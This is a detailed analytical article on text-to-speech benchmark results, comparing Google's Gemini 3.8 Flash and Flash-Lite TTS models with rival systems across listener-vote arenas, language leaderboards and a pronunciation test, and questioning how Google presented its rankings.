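The sentences in the June analysis covered everyday conversation, customer support, media and entertainment, and educational content. The customer-support sentences include booking codes and payment references, which a system can easily misread. Voice Arena also splits its leaderboards by type of use and builds some test material from real calls in banking, insurance and home services.

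An earlier study, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), shows in more detail how Josh Talks has run such tests. Researchers from Josh Talks, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, compared seven systems in ten Indian languages. They recruited 1,915 listeners in three steps. Candidates first had to tell a clean recording from a clearly degraded one. Those who passed judged more recordings and explained their choices. The researchers then trained the people they selected.

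Each system in that study used its recommended default voice, without style instructions. When a system had several voices, the researchers compared it with a rival's voice of the same gender so that a preference for male or female voices would not affect the vote. If Voice Arena's seven-language leaderboard follows the same procedure, its scores measure plain reading in one or a few voices and don't reflect Gemini's style tags or voice design.

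Artificial Analysis's Provider Voice Arena has a similar name but is a separate leaderboard with its own texts and listeners. It doesn't allow ties, which made up 39.8% of the votes in Voice Arena's June analysis.

### The June 2026 votes

The June analysis covers nine systems in every language from Google's table except Mexican Spanish. It predates the 3.8 models, so Google's entry was Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. VoiceArena ranked the systems by the share of votes they won, excluding ties. It also counted how often listeners reported a "hallucination", meaning content that was not in the script.

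| System | Decisive votes won | Clips with reported hallucinations | Comparisons, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 86.9% | 2.7% | 12,737 |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 71.1% | 4.3% | 12,740 |
| Sarvam AI Bulbul-V3 | 53.1% | 6.5% | 2,473 |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | 42.4% | 2.2% | 1,802 |
| Cartesia Sonic-3 | 40.3% | 6.0% | 12,859 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 39.7% | 5.8% | 12,692 |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | 39.6% | 6.1% | 8,137 |
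| xAI Grok TTS | 37.6% | 10.4% | 12,666 |
| Microsoft Dragon HD Omni | 30.8% | 6.5% | 12,668 |

Gemini's 86.9% win rate excludes ties, where listeners had no preference. Across all its comparisons, it won 54%, tied 38% and lost 8%.

Gemini won its largest share of decisive votes in Japanese (91.5%) and its smallest in English (80.9%). VoiceArena attributes this to multilingual ability at the core of Gemini's design, but other systems' weaker Japanese probably explains part of it. Microsoft won 48.6% of its decisive votes in English but only 12.6% in Japanese, and Grok's share was 61.9% in English and 27.5% in Japanese. Listeners called Microsoft's speech robotic in 13.2% of its English clips and 42.6% of its Japanese ones.

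### Reliability against naturalness

VoiceArena concludes that reliability now separates the leading systems more than naturalness does. By reliability it means reading the script correctly, without adding, dropping or garbling words. Its main evidence comes from seven faults that listeners could report. Clips with no reported fault won 45.1% of their comparisons, counting a tie as not winning. The figures for clips with a fault were much lower:

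| Reported fault | Clips | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Severe mispronunciation | 10,641 | 5.1% |
| Added content | 5,236 | 8.3% |
| Missing word | 4,044 | 10.2% |
| Unnatural or robotic voice | 16,873 | 10.5% |
| Irregular pacing | 10,499 | 11.6% |
| Noise or distortion | 3,748 | 17.1% |
| Mild mispronunciation | 16,222 | 18.1% |

Models clearly lost votes when they got words wrong. Listeners forgave slight mispronunciations much more often than severe ones, and they reported the most faults in customer-support sentences, where numbers and codes are common. In their comments, they mentioned misread flight numbers and acronyms spoken as words.

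But the same figures show that naturalness still matters a great deal. A robotic voice was the most common fault. It was almost as damaging as a missing word, and listeners reported it four times as often. Microsoft's poor results in Japanese also came with a sharp rise in reports of robotic speech.

The systems' ranking doesn't closely follow their hallucination rates either. Fish Audio S2 Pro had the lowest rate but won only 42.4% of its decisive votes. Bulbul-V3 had the second-highest rate and finished third. Grok had a much higher hallucination rate in Arabic (18.0%) than in Japanese (10.3%), yet won more often in Arabic.

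VoiceArena warns that one clip can have several faults, so these figures show associations rather than the separate effect of each fault. A listener who already dislikes a clip may also be quicker to report faults in it.

Anand and colleagues reduced that second problem by having listeners cast an overall vote before they saw any detailed questions. The listeners then compared the same two clips on intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, hallucinations and noise. The researchers trained a program to predict the overall vote from these six judgements, and it was right 86.1% of the time in five languages it was not trained on.

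They then found that expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to the predictions, and hallucinations and noise least. This is compatible with VoiceArena's finding that a hallucination nearly always prevents a clip from winning, because listeners reported hallucinations in only about 6% of the clips in the June analysis. Listeners must have based their votes on something else in the other 94%. Anand and colleagues also count correct pronunciation as part of intelligibility, so their category includes some of what VoiceArena calls reliability.

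Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than VoiceArena's. Misread words are among the most damaging faults, but many votes still depend on how expressive and natural the delivery is.

### Google's scores in the seven languages

Google DeepMind compares its new models with systems from three other companies. These were the scores on its product page on 20 November 2026:

| Language | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | ElevenLabs v3 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts |
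|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,061 | 1,087 | 986 | 1,068 | 940 |
| Japanese | 1,232 | 1,152 | 1,048 | no score | 975 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1,104 | 1,134 | 1,040 | 1,080 | 946 |
| Vietnamese | 1,135 | 1,156 | 1,043 | no score | 839 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 1,204 | 1,181 | 1,020 | no score | 911 |
| Hindi | 1,106 | 1,076 | 1,052 | 1,104 | 843 |
| Mexican Spanish | 1,152 | 1,146 | 1,015 | 1,089 | 880 |

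The scores are only comparable within a row. Flash TTS scores higher in Japanese than in English because it is further ahead of the other systems in Japanese, though it may not speak Japanese any better. In the study by Anand and colleagues, the scores of the seven systems average exactly 1,000, so each score measures how far a system is above or below that average. If Voice Arena sets its scale in the same way, weak competitors in one language would raise the leader's score there.

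Google may have added Mexican Spanish and Hindi to the page after first writing it. The sentence that lists the languages has an "and" before the fifth, Modern Standard Arabic, as if the list once ended there, but these two follow it. Voice Arena had leaderboards for all seven languages by 1 September, three weeks before the launch, but the new models' results in Mexican Spanish and Hindi may have arrived later.

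The Elo formula converts the score gaps into expected shares of the vote. The table below compares each Gemini model with the highest-scoring rival in each language.

| Language | Best rival in Google's table | Flash TTS: gap and expected share | Flash-Lite TTS: gap and expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Sonic 3.6 | −7 (49%) | +19 (53%) |
| Japanese | ElevenLabs v3 | +184 (74%) | +104 (65%) |
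| Brazilian Portuguese | Sonic 3.6 | +24 (53%) | +54 (58%) |
| Vietnamese | ElevenLabs v3 | +92 (63%) | +113 (66%) |
| Modern Standard Arabic | ElevenLabs v3 | +184 (74%) | +161 (72%) |
| Hindi | Sonic 3.6 | +2 (50%) | −28 (46%) |
| Mexican Spanish | Sonic 3.6 | +63 (59%) | +57 (58%) |

What these percentages mean depends on how Voice Arena counts ties. In the June analysis, about 40 votes in 100 were ties. At that rate, if Voice Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, Flash TTS's 74% share against ElevenLabs v3 in Japanese would mean 54 wins, 40 ties and 6 losses in 100 comparisons. If it ignores ties, the 74% would apply only to the other 60 votes, giving Flash TTS about 45 wins and 15 losses. Either way, Flash TTS would be well ahead but would win only about half of all comparisons outright.

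### The claim of "top positions"

Google says the two models take "top positions amongst competitors," and both do outscore every listed rival in five of the seven languages: Japanese, Brazilian Portuguese, Vietnamese, Modern Standard Arabic and Mexican Spanish. In English, Sonic 3.6 ranks between Flash-Lite TTS and Flash TTS. In Hindi, Flash TTS scores 2 points above Sonic 3.6, and Flash-Lite TTS scores 28 points below it.

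Different Google models came first in English and Hindi. Entering two models also gave Google two chances to come first in each language. If both were exactly as good as Sonic 3.6, sampling error would still put one of them first about two times in three. A customer who wants to use one Google model for all seven languages will get one that scores slightly below Sonic 3.6 in at least one of them.

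Google DeepMind's page gives no confidence intervals or vote counts for these scores, though Voice Arena publishes intervals with its own rankings. Vote counts from the June analysis allow a rough estimate of how wide the intervals might be. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had from 873 decisive votes in Vietnamese to 1,847 in Arabic. If it had won half of them, the margin of error on its score would be about ±23 points in Vietnamese and ±16 in Arabic. The margin on the difference between two systems' scores would be larger, because both scores are uncertain.

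If the newer scores are based on similar numbers of votes, English and Hindi are too close to call. Flash TTS's 24-point lead in Brazilian Portuguese could also be due to chance, but Flash-Lite TTS's 54-point lead there probably isn't. The leads in Japanese, Vietnamese, Modern Standard Arabic and Mexican Spanish are well outside the margin. Anand and colleagues similarly found that 100 to 200 listeners were enough to put systems in a stable order overall, but that the scores of neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

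### The missing rivals

Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 is the strongest rival in all four languages where it has a score. It has no score in Japanese, Vietnamese or Modern Standard Arabic, the three languages where Google's lead is largest. Google DeepMind doesn't explain the missing scores. Cartesia's earlier Sonic-3 was in 12,859 comparisons in the June analysis, slightly more than Grok's total across all six languages, so Voice Arena almost certainly tested Sonic-3 in these three languages.

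Sonic 3.6's scores in the other four languages allow a rough estimate of how it would affect the rankings in Japanese, Arabic and Vietnamese. It beats ElevenLabs v3 by 40 points in Brazilian Portuguese, 52 in Hindi, 74 in Mexican Spanish and 82 in English. If it also beat ElevenLabs v3 by 82 points in Japanese and Arabic, Flash TTS would still lead it by 102 points in each and could expect 64% of the vote. In Vietnamese, the same margin would reduce Flash TTS's lead from 92 points to 10, and Flash-Lite TTS's from 113 to 31. The first places in Japanese and Arabic therefore look fairly safe, but the one in Vietnamese looks less so. Sonic 3.6 could do considerably better or worse than this estimate, because a system's quality can vary a lot between languages, as Microsoft's results show.

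Sarvam AI, Fish Audio, MiniMax, xAI and Microsoft were in the June analysis but aren't in Google's table. Their systems all finished behind ElevenLabs v3 in June, but newer versions might not. Cartesia's Sonic-3 finished far behind ElevenLabs v3 too, but its successor, Sonic 3.6, now scores higher than ElevenLabs v3 in every language where both have scores. Google's table also lacks ElevenLabs v4, which was almost level with the new Gemini models on Hume AI's leaderboard in October.

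## Artificial Analysis's listener votes and pronunciation test

On 23 September, the day Google released the two models, Flash TTS ranked second in the Provider Voice Arena, Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of listeners' votes. It also ranked first on Pronunciation Robustness, a test in which reviewers check whether a system reads difficult text correctly. By early December, newer systems from ElevenLabs, Alibaba and Fish Audio had reached the top of the listener leaderboard, and Fish Audio's system also led the pronunciation test.

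Artificial Analysis says speech companies do not pay it for a listing or a favourable result. Hume AI and Josh Talks, by contrast, have customers of the kind they rank.

### How the Provider Voice Arena works

For this arena, Artificial Analysis normally picks eight voices from each maker's catalogue: two men and two women with US accents, and the same number with UK accents. It looks for voices that the maker displays prominently and leaves out any that are far from neutral, such as those with a heavily stylised regional accent. If a maker has no British male voice, for example, the system skips comparisons that need one. Open models often come without voices of their own, so they imitate recordings of professional actors.

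A company with many voices can ask for particular ones to be tested. Google has more than 2,000, but it is not known whether it requested any. Even so, eight voices are a broader sample than Hume AI used in its July tests, which included only the default voice for each system.

A listener hears two clips of the same text, in random order, from voices of the same gender and accent group. The listener can vote only after both clips have played for a minimum time, which is three seconds on Artificial Analysis's public voting page, *Speech Arena*. The company converts all clips to the same format and loudness, so a system can't win votes by being louder.

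The texts fall into four categories: customer service, entertainment, knowledge sharing and assistants. Some contain strings of letters and digits, so a system that misreads a booking code can lose votes here too. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking for each category and each of the two accents, so an audiobook publisher might learn more from the entertainment ranking than from the overall one.

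Artificial Analysis generates each recording once and uses it for every vote. This keeps the comparisons consistent, but an unusually good or bad reading stays in the test. More votes make the ratings of those recordings more precise but don't measure how much a system's readings vary between attempts. Hume AI's three recordings per prompt capture some of that variation.

Most of the votes come from a paid panel of native English speakers in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the rest come from visitors to the website. Visitors see the systems' names after each vote, so regular visitors could learn to recognise a company's voices, but paid listeners never see the names. Artificial Analysis uses automatic checks to remove low-quality votes and compares the two groups' rankings to see whether they agree.

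Artificial Analysis enters new systems in a disproportionate number of comparisons so that they collect votes quickly. It limits how many of these can be against the same opponent, and its rating calculation gives less weight to pairings that recur often. Otherwise, a new system could owe its rating mainly to comparisons with one rival that happened to be weak where it was strong. The company found that changing the strength of this weighting made little difference to its rankings.

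Artificial Analysis doesn't allow ties, so a modest lead there can reflect the same preferences as a much larger lead on a leaderboard that discards ties. Suppose 45 of 100 listeners prefer system A, 15 prefer system B and 40 hear no difference. If those 40 have to guess, A gets about 65 votes and leads by 108 Elo points. If the leaderboard ignores those 40, A gets three-quarters of the remaining votes and leads by 191 points.

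### The Controlled Voice Arena

To keep listeners' taste in voices out of the result, Artificial Analysis runs a second leaderboard, the Controlled Voice Arena, where both systems in a comparison imitate the same person. This makes differences in pacing, intonation, pronunciation and sound quality matter more. Professionals recorded the eight English reference voices, which have the same mix of genders and accents as those in the first arena.

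The controlled arena also tests voice cloning, because a system has to copy a voice well before it can read well in it. Some systems have less audio to copy from, since Artificial Analysis supplies the full recording only if the system accepts it, and otherwise a cut of roughly 5 to 15 seconds. The Provider Voice Arena is more useful to a customer who plans to use a ready-made voice, and the controlled arena is more useful to one who wants to clone a presenter's voice.

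Neither Artificial Analysis nor Google DeepMind has reported a Controlled Voice Arena rating for the 3.8 models. The results Artificial Analysis announced came from its other two tests. Flash TTS can clone voices, so it could take part if the people in the reference recordings passed Google's consent check.

Ratings from the Controlled Voice Arena would help check Google's claims about languages other than English. It covers nine such languages, including the six for which Google cites Voice Arena (Japanese, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi and Spanish). Each has one male and one female reference voice and a panel of native speakers. Ratings from this second group of listeners could confirm Google's large leads in Japanese and Arabic, or show that those leads depend on Voice Arena's texts and voices.

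Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS led the controlled arena in late September with a score of 1,177, according to *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That score isn't comparable with Provider Voice Arena scores, which have their own reference point.

### Second place in September

Flash TTS had a rating on the day of its release, so listeners must have voted on it before the public could use it. Google probably gave Artificial Analysis early access, as the pronunciation result from the same day also suggests.

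SpeechifyAI, the company behind the rival system Simba, recorded the leaderboard that day. SpeechifyAI's *Best TTS APIs 2026* (2026) gives these scores, among others, for the 92 systems then listed:

| System | Score on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inworld Realtime TTS-2 | 1,245 |
| Simba 3.2 | 1,237 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 1,235 |
| Luna TTS | 1,230 |
| Inworld Realtime TTS-2 Flash | 1,210 |
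| StepAudio 2.5 TTS | 1,199 |

Flash TTS ranked second, with only one system above it, so it must have scored at least as much as Simba's 1,237. If Inworld's system led, Flash TTS scored between 1,237 and 1,245. If another system led, it scored at least 1,245. Flash-Lite TTS ranked fourth at best, behind Flash TTS, Inworld and Simba. These score limits could be off by a few points because Artificial Analysis recalculates the ratings several times a day.

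The order of these systems is uncertain, partly because a new system's rating is usually based on a limited number of votes. When Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-TTS took first place in June, it had appeared in 962 comparisons, and Artificial Analysis gave its score a margin of 16 points either way. The top four systems in the table are 15 points apart, and a system with a 15-point lead over another would win 52% of the votes between them. With a similar margin, Flash TTS could have been first or fifth in listeners' real preferences, unless its score was well above 1,245.

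How Inworld compares with Google also depends on the benchmark. Its TTS-2 had the lowest overall score in Google's Hume AI table, 0.576 against 0.914 for Flash-Lite TTS. At Artificial Analysis, what appears to be the same system scored 10 points more than Flash-Lite TTS. Hume AI's listeners heard one voice and graded acting, sarcasm and emotional strain, among other things, while Artificial Analysis's listeners chose between two readings in matched voices.

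### The lead from July to December

The leader of the Provider Voice Arena changed repeatedly in the second half of the year. In July, Alibaba's new Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus led with 1,236 points, two more than Simba 3.2, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition*. By early August, both scores had fallen slightly and Artificial Analysis had Simba two points ahead, effectively a tie.

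| Date in 2026 | Highest-rated system | Maker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | Alibaba | 1,236 |
| Early August | Simba 3.2 | SpeechifyAI | 1,229 |
| Mid-November | Eleven v4 | ElevenLabs | 1,341 |
| End of November | Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus | Alibaba | 1,349 |

Simba 3.2 had lost first place by 13 October but was still in the top ten of the 96 systems then ranked. SpeechifyAI's *Hume Octave 2 alternatives* (2026) gives Simba's score that day as 1,244 ± 13 and notes that this interval overlapped those of the systems ranked just above and below it.

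Flash-Lite TTS was probably in the top ten on the same date, slightly above Simba. Three weeks earlier, it had been two points below Simba. According to SpeechifyAI's *Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard* (2026), every system rated above Simba cost at least 1.7 times as much, and the next-lowest price in the top ten was $11 per million characters, the same as Flash-Lite TTS's price in September.

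The leading score then rose. Artificial Analysis listed Eleven v4 at 1,341 points in mid-November and, about two weeks later, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus in first place with 1,349. An eight-point difference between scores from separate days isn't enough to tell which model listeners prefer.

Fish Audio, a voice-AI company, joined them on 2 December with S3 Pro. *Fish Audio S3 Pro* (Cao, 2026), written by the company's chief executive, describes the system as tied for first overall on the Speech Arena, Artificial Analysis's listener vote. The tie is presumably statistical, since Artificial Analysis orders systems by their unrounded scores and publishes a range of possible ranks for each.

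### Better speech or a changed scale

The leading score rose by 112 points between early August and mid-November, but a score can also rise when the speech stays the same.

One possible cause is the arena's reference point, Zonos-v0.1, a system released in February 2025 whose score is fixed at 1,000 points. Zonos ranked 72nd of 92 in early August. Artificial Analysis replaces some of the arena's texts over time, and if Zonos did worse on the new texts than on the old ones, all the other scores would rise.

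A change of listeners could have a similar effect. Suppose 60% of attentive listeners prefer one system to another, which is a lead of 70 points. If one voter in five clicks at random, the better system gets only 58% of the votes and its lead shrinks to 56 points. Replacing the careless voters with a paid panel would restore the 70 points. Artificial Analysis describes only its current practice in its methodology and doesn't say when it introduced its paid panel.

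Judging by the scores of older systems, the scale barely changed between early August and at least 13 October. Those scores are comparable over time because Artificial Analysis gives a materially updated system a new entry without the old votes. Between early August and 23 September, StepAudio 2.5 TTS stayed at 1,199, Simba 3.2 gained 8 points and Luna TTS gained 25. A shift in the reference point would have raised all three by about the same amount. Simba gained another 7 points by 13 October, and its total gain of 15 is within the margin of error.

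Separate evidence also indicates that Eleven v4, one of the new leaders, is much better than its predecessor, Eleven v3. In the arena, v3 had 1,173 points in early August, 168 fewer than v4 in November. On Hume AI's leaderboard in October, which used different texts and listeners, v4 scored 0.90 and v3 scored 0.71. Most of the rise in arena scores is therefore probably genuine. However, the older systems' scores only run to mid-October, so a later change in the method or the panel could account for some of the rise.

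Google held second place for less than three months. Eleven v4, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus and, if Cao's claim refers to the Provider Voice Arena, S3 Pro have all reached the top since the launch. That probably leaves Flash TTS in fourth place or lower in early December, with Flash-Lite TTS near it or further down.

How far Flash TTS trails the top system depends on its exact score. If Inworld's system led in September, Flash TTS's score that month was about 100 points below the one Eleven v4 later received. If the scale stayed stable, Flash TTS would be expected to win about 36% of the votes in a direct comparison with Eleven v4. Hume AI's index gave the two nearly equal scores in October, so the new leaders' advantage may be specific to the kind of reading that Artificial Analysis tests.

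### The rivals missing from Google's tables

Google's launch tables left out the two systems that had just beaten its previous model in this arena. The table below lists the arena's top ten systems from early August, each with the closest entry from the same maker in the tables on Google DeepMind's page.

| Rank in early August 2026 | System | Score | Same maker's entry in Google's tables |
|---|---|---|---|
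| 1 | Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | none |
| 2 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1,227 | none |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,212 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS |
| 4 | Luna TTS | 1,205 | none |
| 5 | Sonic 3.5 | 1,202 | Sonic 3.6 |
| 6 | StepAudio 2.5 TTS | 1,199 | none |
| 7 | Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | 1,196 | TTS-2 |
| 8 | Lightning V3.1 Pro | 1,190 | none |
| 9 | Inworld Realtime TTS-2, research preview | 1,189 | TTS-2 |
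| 10 | Eleven v3 | 1,173 | Eleven v3 |

Five of the nine rival systems came from companies that don't appear in Google's tables. ElevenLabs is the only rival company in all three of Google's comparison tables. Its Eleven v3 appears in two of them and ranked tenth here.

The omissions have some innocent explanations. Neither Simba nor Qwen-Audio was among the nine systems in Voice Arena's June analysis, so Google may have had no Voice Arena scores for them. Simba 3.2 supports only English, according to SpeechifyAI's *Product updates*, so it could not appear in six of the seven language comparisons. Adding Simba to the Hume AI table would not have hurt Google, since Simba scored 0.75 in October, below the 0.840 of Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, which Google included.

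Eleven v4 probably came out too late for the launch tables. According to SpeechifyAI, ElevenLabs' price list included v3 but not v4 on 28 September, five days after the launch. On 20 November, Google's page still compared its models with v3, although v4 had already led the arena. The page included none of the three strongest rivals, which were Eleven v4, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus and the latest Simba.

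### How Pronunciation Robustness works

A listener who prefers a warm voice may forgive it a misread date, but a caller who needs the date can't. Pronunciation Robustness therefore ignores preference. Every system reads the same fixed set of English sentences in a single US voice, and each sentence contains one or more highlighted passages, called spans, that are easy to get wrong. Artificial Analysis sorts them into four categories:

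| Category | What the system has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Choose between two readings of one spelling | "wound" as an injury or as the past tense of "wind" |
| Shorthand | Expand numbers, dates and units | 6'2" |
| Exact sequences | Speak codes, file paths and email addresses in full | .env.local |
| Standalone terms | Pronounce brand, place and technical names | Arkansas |

Abbreviations can combine two of these difficulties. Turner (2026), in *Fish Audio's S3 Pro ranks first on a voice AI pronunciation benchmark*, gives the example of "St.", which means "Street" in one address and "Saint" in another.

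Artificial Analysis sends each system the text exactly as written. Some systems have a setting that converts numbers and symbols into words before reading them aloud, which Artificial Analysis leaves at its default. A customer who switches it on, or who converts the text with other software first, may hear fewer errors than there were in the test.

Reviewers come from the same kind of paid panel as the arena's listeners. They hear the clips in random order without the systems' names, and some clips have known answers. Artificial Analysis removes any reviewer who gets one of these clips wrong and discards all of that person's judgements. It publishes a system's score only after at least three reviewers have judged at least 95% of the clips.

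For each span, reviewers answer whether the system pronounced it "naturally and correctly", with a choice of "Yes", "No" and "I could not tell". The list of accepted readings includes both US and British variants. The score is the share of positive answers among the definite ones:

score = Yes / (Yes + No)

In this invented example, three reviewers judge four spans:

| Span | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
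|---|---|---|---|
| 6'2" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| wound | No | No | No |
| .env.local | Yes | Yes | No |
| façade | Yes | Yes | Could not tell |

Excluding the uncertain answer, there are seven Yes answers and four No answers, so the score is 64%. The system misread "wound" clearly enough that every reviewer noticed, but the reviewers disagreed about ".env.local", perhaps because one of them expected to hear the first dot.

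Three reviewers' answers about the same span aren't independent, since a plain mistake will get three No answers. The company allows for this when it calculates its confidence intervals. Suppose a test had 200 spans with three reviewers each, and a system scored 95%. Treating all 600 answers as independent would give a margin of about 1.7 points either way. If the reviewers always agreed, the test would have only 200 independent observations, and the margin would be 3 points.

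The sentences are fixed, so scores from September and December can be compared, unlike scores in the arena. But developers can also tune their systems for a fixed test. Artificial Analysis publishes example clips for every system, so developers can see what kinds of text to tune for. Tuning on those examples might not help with other names and codes.

### The pronunciation results

Flash TTS's first place in September lasted ten weeks at most. By 2 December Fish Audio's S3 Pro led with 95.8%, as both Turner and Cao report. Cao also gives scores for three other systems:

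| System | Spans judged correct | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fish Audio S3 Pro | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| ElevenLabs v4 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Fish Audio S2.1 Pro | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 74.4% | 25.6% |

Flash TTS can't have scored higher than S3 Pro's 95.8%, because all systems read the same sentences and S3 Pro is now first. Fish Audio released S2.1 Pro in June, so if Artificial Analysis had already tested it by September, Flash TTS must have scored at least 88.1% to come first. A system that scored 88.1% would make almost three times as many errors as one that scored 95.8%.

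Sonic 3.6 was about level with Google's models in Voice Arena's English and Hindi votes, but reviewers rejected a quarter of its difficult spans in the pronunciation test. Ordinary sentences contain few such spans, so a system can please most listeners and still be a poor choice for reading out account numbers. For that kind of work, Google's first place on the pronunciation test was a better reason to choose Flash TTS than its small lead over Sonic in the votes.

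Scores also differ by category, as the results for Fish Audio's two systems show:

| Category | S3 Pro | S2.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Context | 97.1% | 86.1% |
| Standalone terms | 92.9% | 87.3% |
| Exact sequences | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Overall | 95.8% | 88.1% |

Exact sequences are the hardest category for both. Even S3 Pro gets about one in eleven wrong, and a single wrong character makes an email address useless. Cao claims first place for S3 Pro overall and on shorthand, but not in the other three categories, so other systems probably lead those, possibly including Flash TTS.

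The overall score gives more weight to the easier categories. The plain average of S3 Pro's four category scores is 94.6%, but its overall score is 95.8%. For the overall score to be that high, shorthand and context must make up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all judgements. The exact sequences score is therefore more useful to a company that mainly reads out codes and addresses, and it may rank systems differently from the overall score.

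## The gain over Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, and Flash against Flash-Lite

In Google DeepMind's tables, both 3.8 models score much higher than the company's previous speech model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, for dialogue between two speakers, but barely higher for following a style tag. In Voice Arena, Flash TTS is well ahead of the older model in Japanese, Modern Standard Arabic and Mexican Spanish, but only slightly ahead in English. Flash-Lite TTS scores close to Flash TTS on most tests and costs a third less.

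### The earlier model's record

Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS on 15 April 2026. It entered Artificial Analysis's listener leaderboard in second place with 1,211 points, just behind Inworld TTS 1.5 Max with 1,215 and ahead of Eleven v3 with 1,179, as eWeek reported. It stayed near the top until August:

| Date in 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Rank | Highest-rated rival | Eleven v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
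| 15–16 April | 1,211 | 2 | Inworld TTS 1.5 Max, 1,215 | 1,179 |
| April or May | 1,204 | 2 | Inworld TTS 1.5 Max, 1,208 | 1,176 |
| 3 June | 1,214 | 2 | Fun-Realtime-TTS, 1,219 | not reported |
| June or July | 1,222 | 2 | Fun-Realtime-TTS, 1,224 | not reported |
| Early August | 1,212 | 3 | Simba 3.2, 1,229 | 1,173 |

Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini directly behind Fun-Realtime-TTS, which was new in June, so Gemini had probably led the leaderboard just before that. Gemini also came first on the VOICE-H benchmark in August.

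The model's score moved between 1,204 and 1,222 without any change to the model, as new votes and texts shifted the ratings. Subtracting an April score from a later one would mix any real improvement with that movement. Flash-Lite TTS scored 1,235 on 23 September, 23 points more than the older model in early August. Luna TTS gained 25 points over the same weeks without a new version, so the 23-point difference could reflect better speech or only a shift in the ratings.

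Comparisons between scores from the same day are more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS led Eleven v3 by 32 points at launch, 28 soon afterwards and 39 in August. On the August leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the previous generation's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS 1,037 points, 175 fewer than 3.1 Flash TTS. With that gap, listeners would be expected to choose the newer model 73% of the time.

### Dialogue and style tags at Hume AI

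Google DeepMind's table of Hume AI results gives the older model's scores alongside those of the new ones.

| Test | 3.1 Flash TTS | 3.8 Flash TTS | Gain | Gain for 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Quality Index | 0.783 | 0.920 | +0.137 | +0.131 |
| Human-like variation | 3.95 | 4.58 | +0.63 | +0.56 |
| Multispeaker | 3.60 | 4.14 | +0.54 | +0.50 |
| Style tag control, single tag | 4.31 | 4.34 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

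Google DeepMind says the new models have "major improvements in long-form stability and dual-speaker screenplay control". The multispeaker scores support the claim about dual-speaker control, since a gain of 0.54 would be hard to explain by chance even with only 100 recordings per system.

The evidence for better long-form stability is less direct, because the table has no score for it. The closest measure is human-like variation, where the large gain suggests steadier performance in conversation but doesn't show that a voice stays the same through a long chapter.

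Stability matters more for the new models because they can produce much longer recordings. A model's output limit is set in tokens, the small units in which it generates audio, and Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* counts 25 of them per second. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview* gives the older model's limit as 16,384 tokens, which is about 11 minutes of speech. The new limit of 64,000 allows about 43 minutes. An audiobook publisher using the older model had to split a long chapter into several requests, and the pieces might not match. With the new models, the chapter may fit into one request, but the voice then has to stay consistent for about four times as long.

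The style-tag score changed by only 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. Tags were the big new feature of the previous release, according to The Decoder's *Google ships its most expressive Gemini 3.1 text-to-speech model yet*. With 4.31 points, 3.1 Flash TTS already outscored every rival in Google's table on this test.

The gain on the overall index looks large partly because 3.1 Flash TTS scored lower than older Gemini models. On Hume AI's leaderboard of 19 October, Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS scored 0.86, while 3.1 Flash TTS scored 0.78. 3.8 Flash TTS scored only about 0.04 higher than 2.5 Pro TTS, so about 70% of the gain that Google reports reverses the drop from 2.5 Pro TTS to 3.1 Flash TTS.

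Listeners at Artificial Analysis ranked the older models in the opposite order, putting 3.1 Flash TTS 180 points above 2.5 Pro TTS in early August. Whether 3.1 was better or worse than 2.5 Pro, and how much 3.8 improves on 3.1, therefore depends on whether a customer needs a directed performance or a natural reading.

### Changes by language in Voice Arena

Voice Arena's scores let readers compare the models in each of the seven languages, assuming Google took all the scores in a row from the same day. The first two columns of figures show how far each new model is above or below 3.1 Flash TTS, and the last compares the new models with each other.

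| Language | Flash TTS against 3.1 | Flash-Lite TTS against 3.1 | Flash TTS against Flash-Lite TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +10 | +36 | −26 |
| Japanese | +84 | +4 | +80 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | +10 | +40 | −30 |
| Vietnamese | +36 | +57 | −21 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | +69 | +46 | +23 |
| Hindi | +20 | −10 | +30 |
| Mexican Spanish | +60 | +54 | +6 |

Flash TTS gained the most in Japanese, where its 84-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS corresponds to an expected 62% of votes. It gained the least in English and Brazilian Portuguese, where its 10-point leads correspond to an expected 51%, an advantage few customers would notice.

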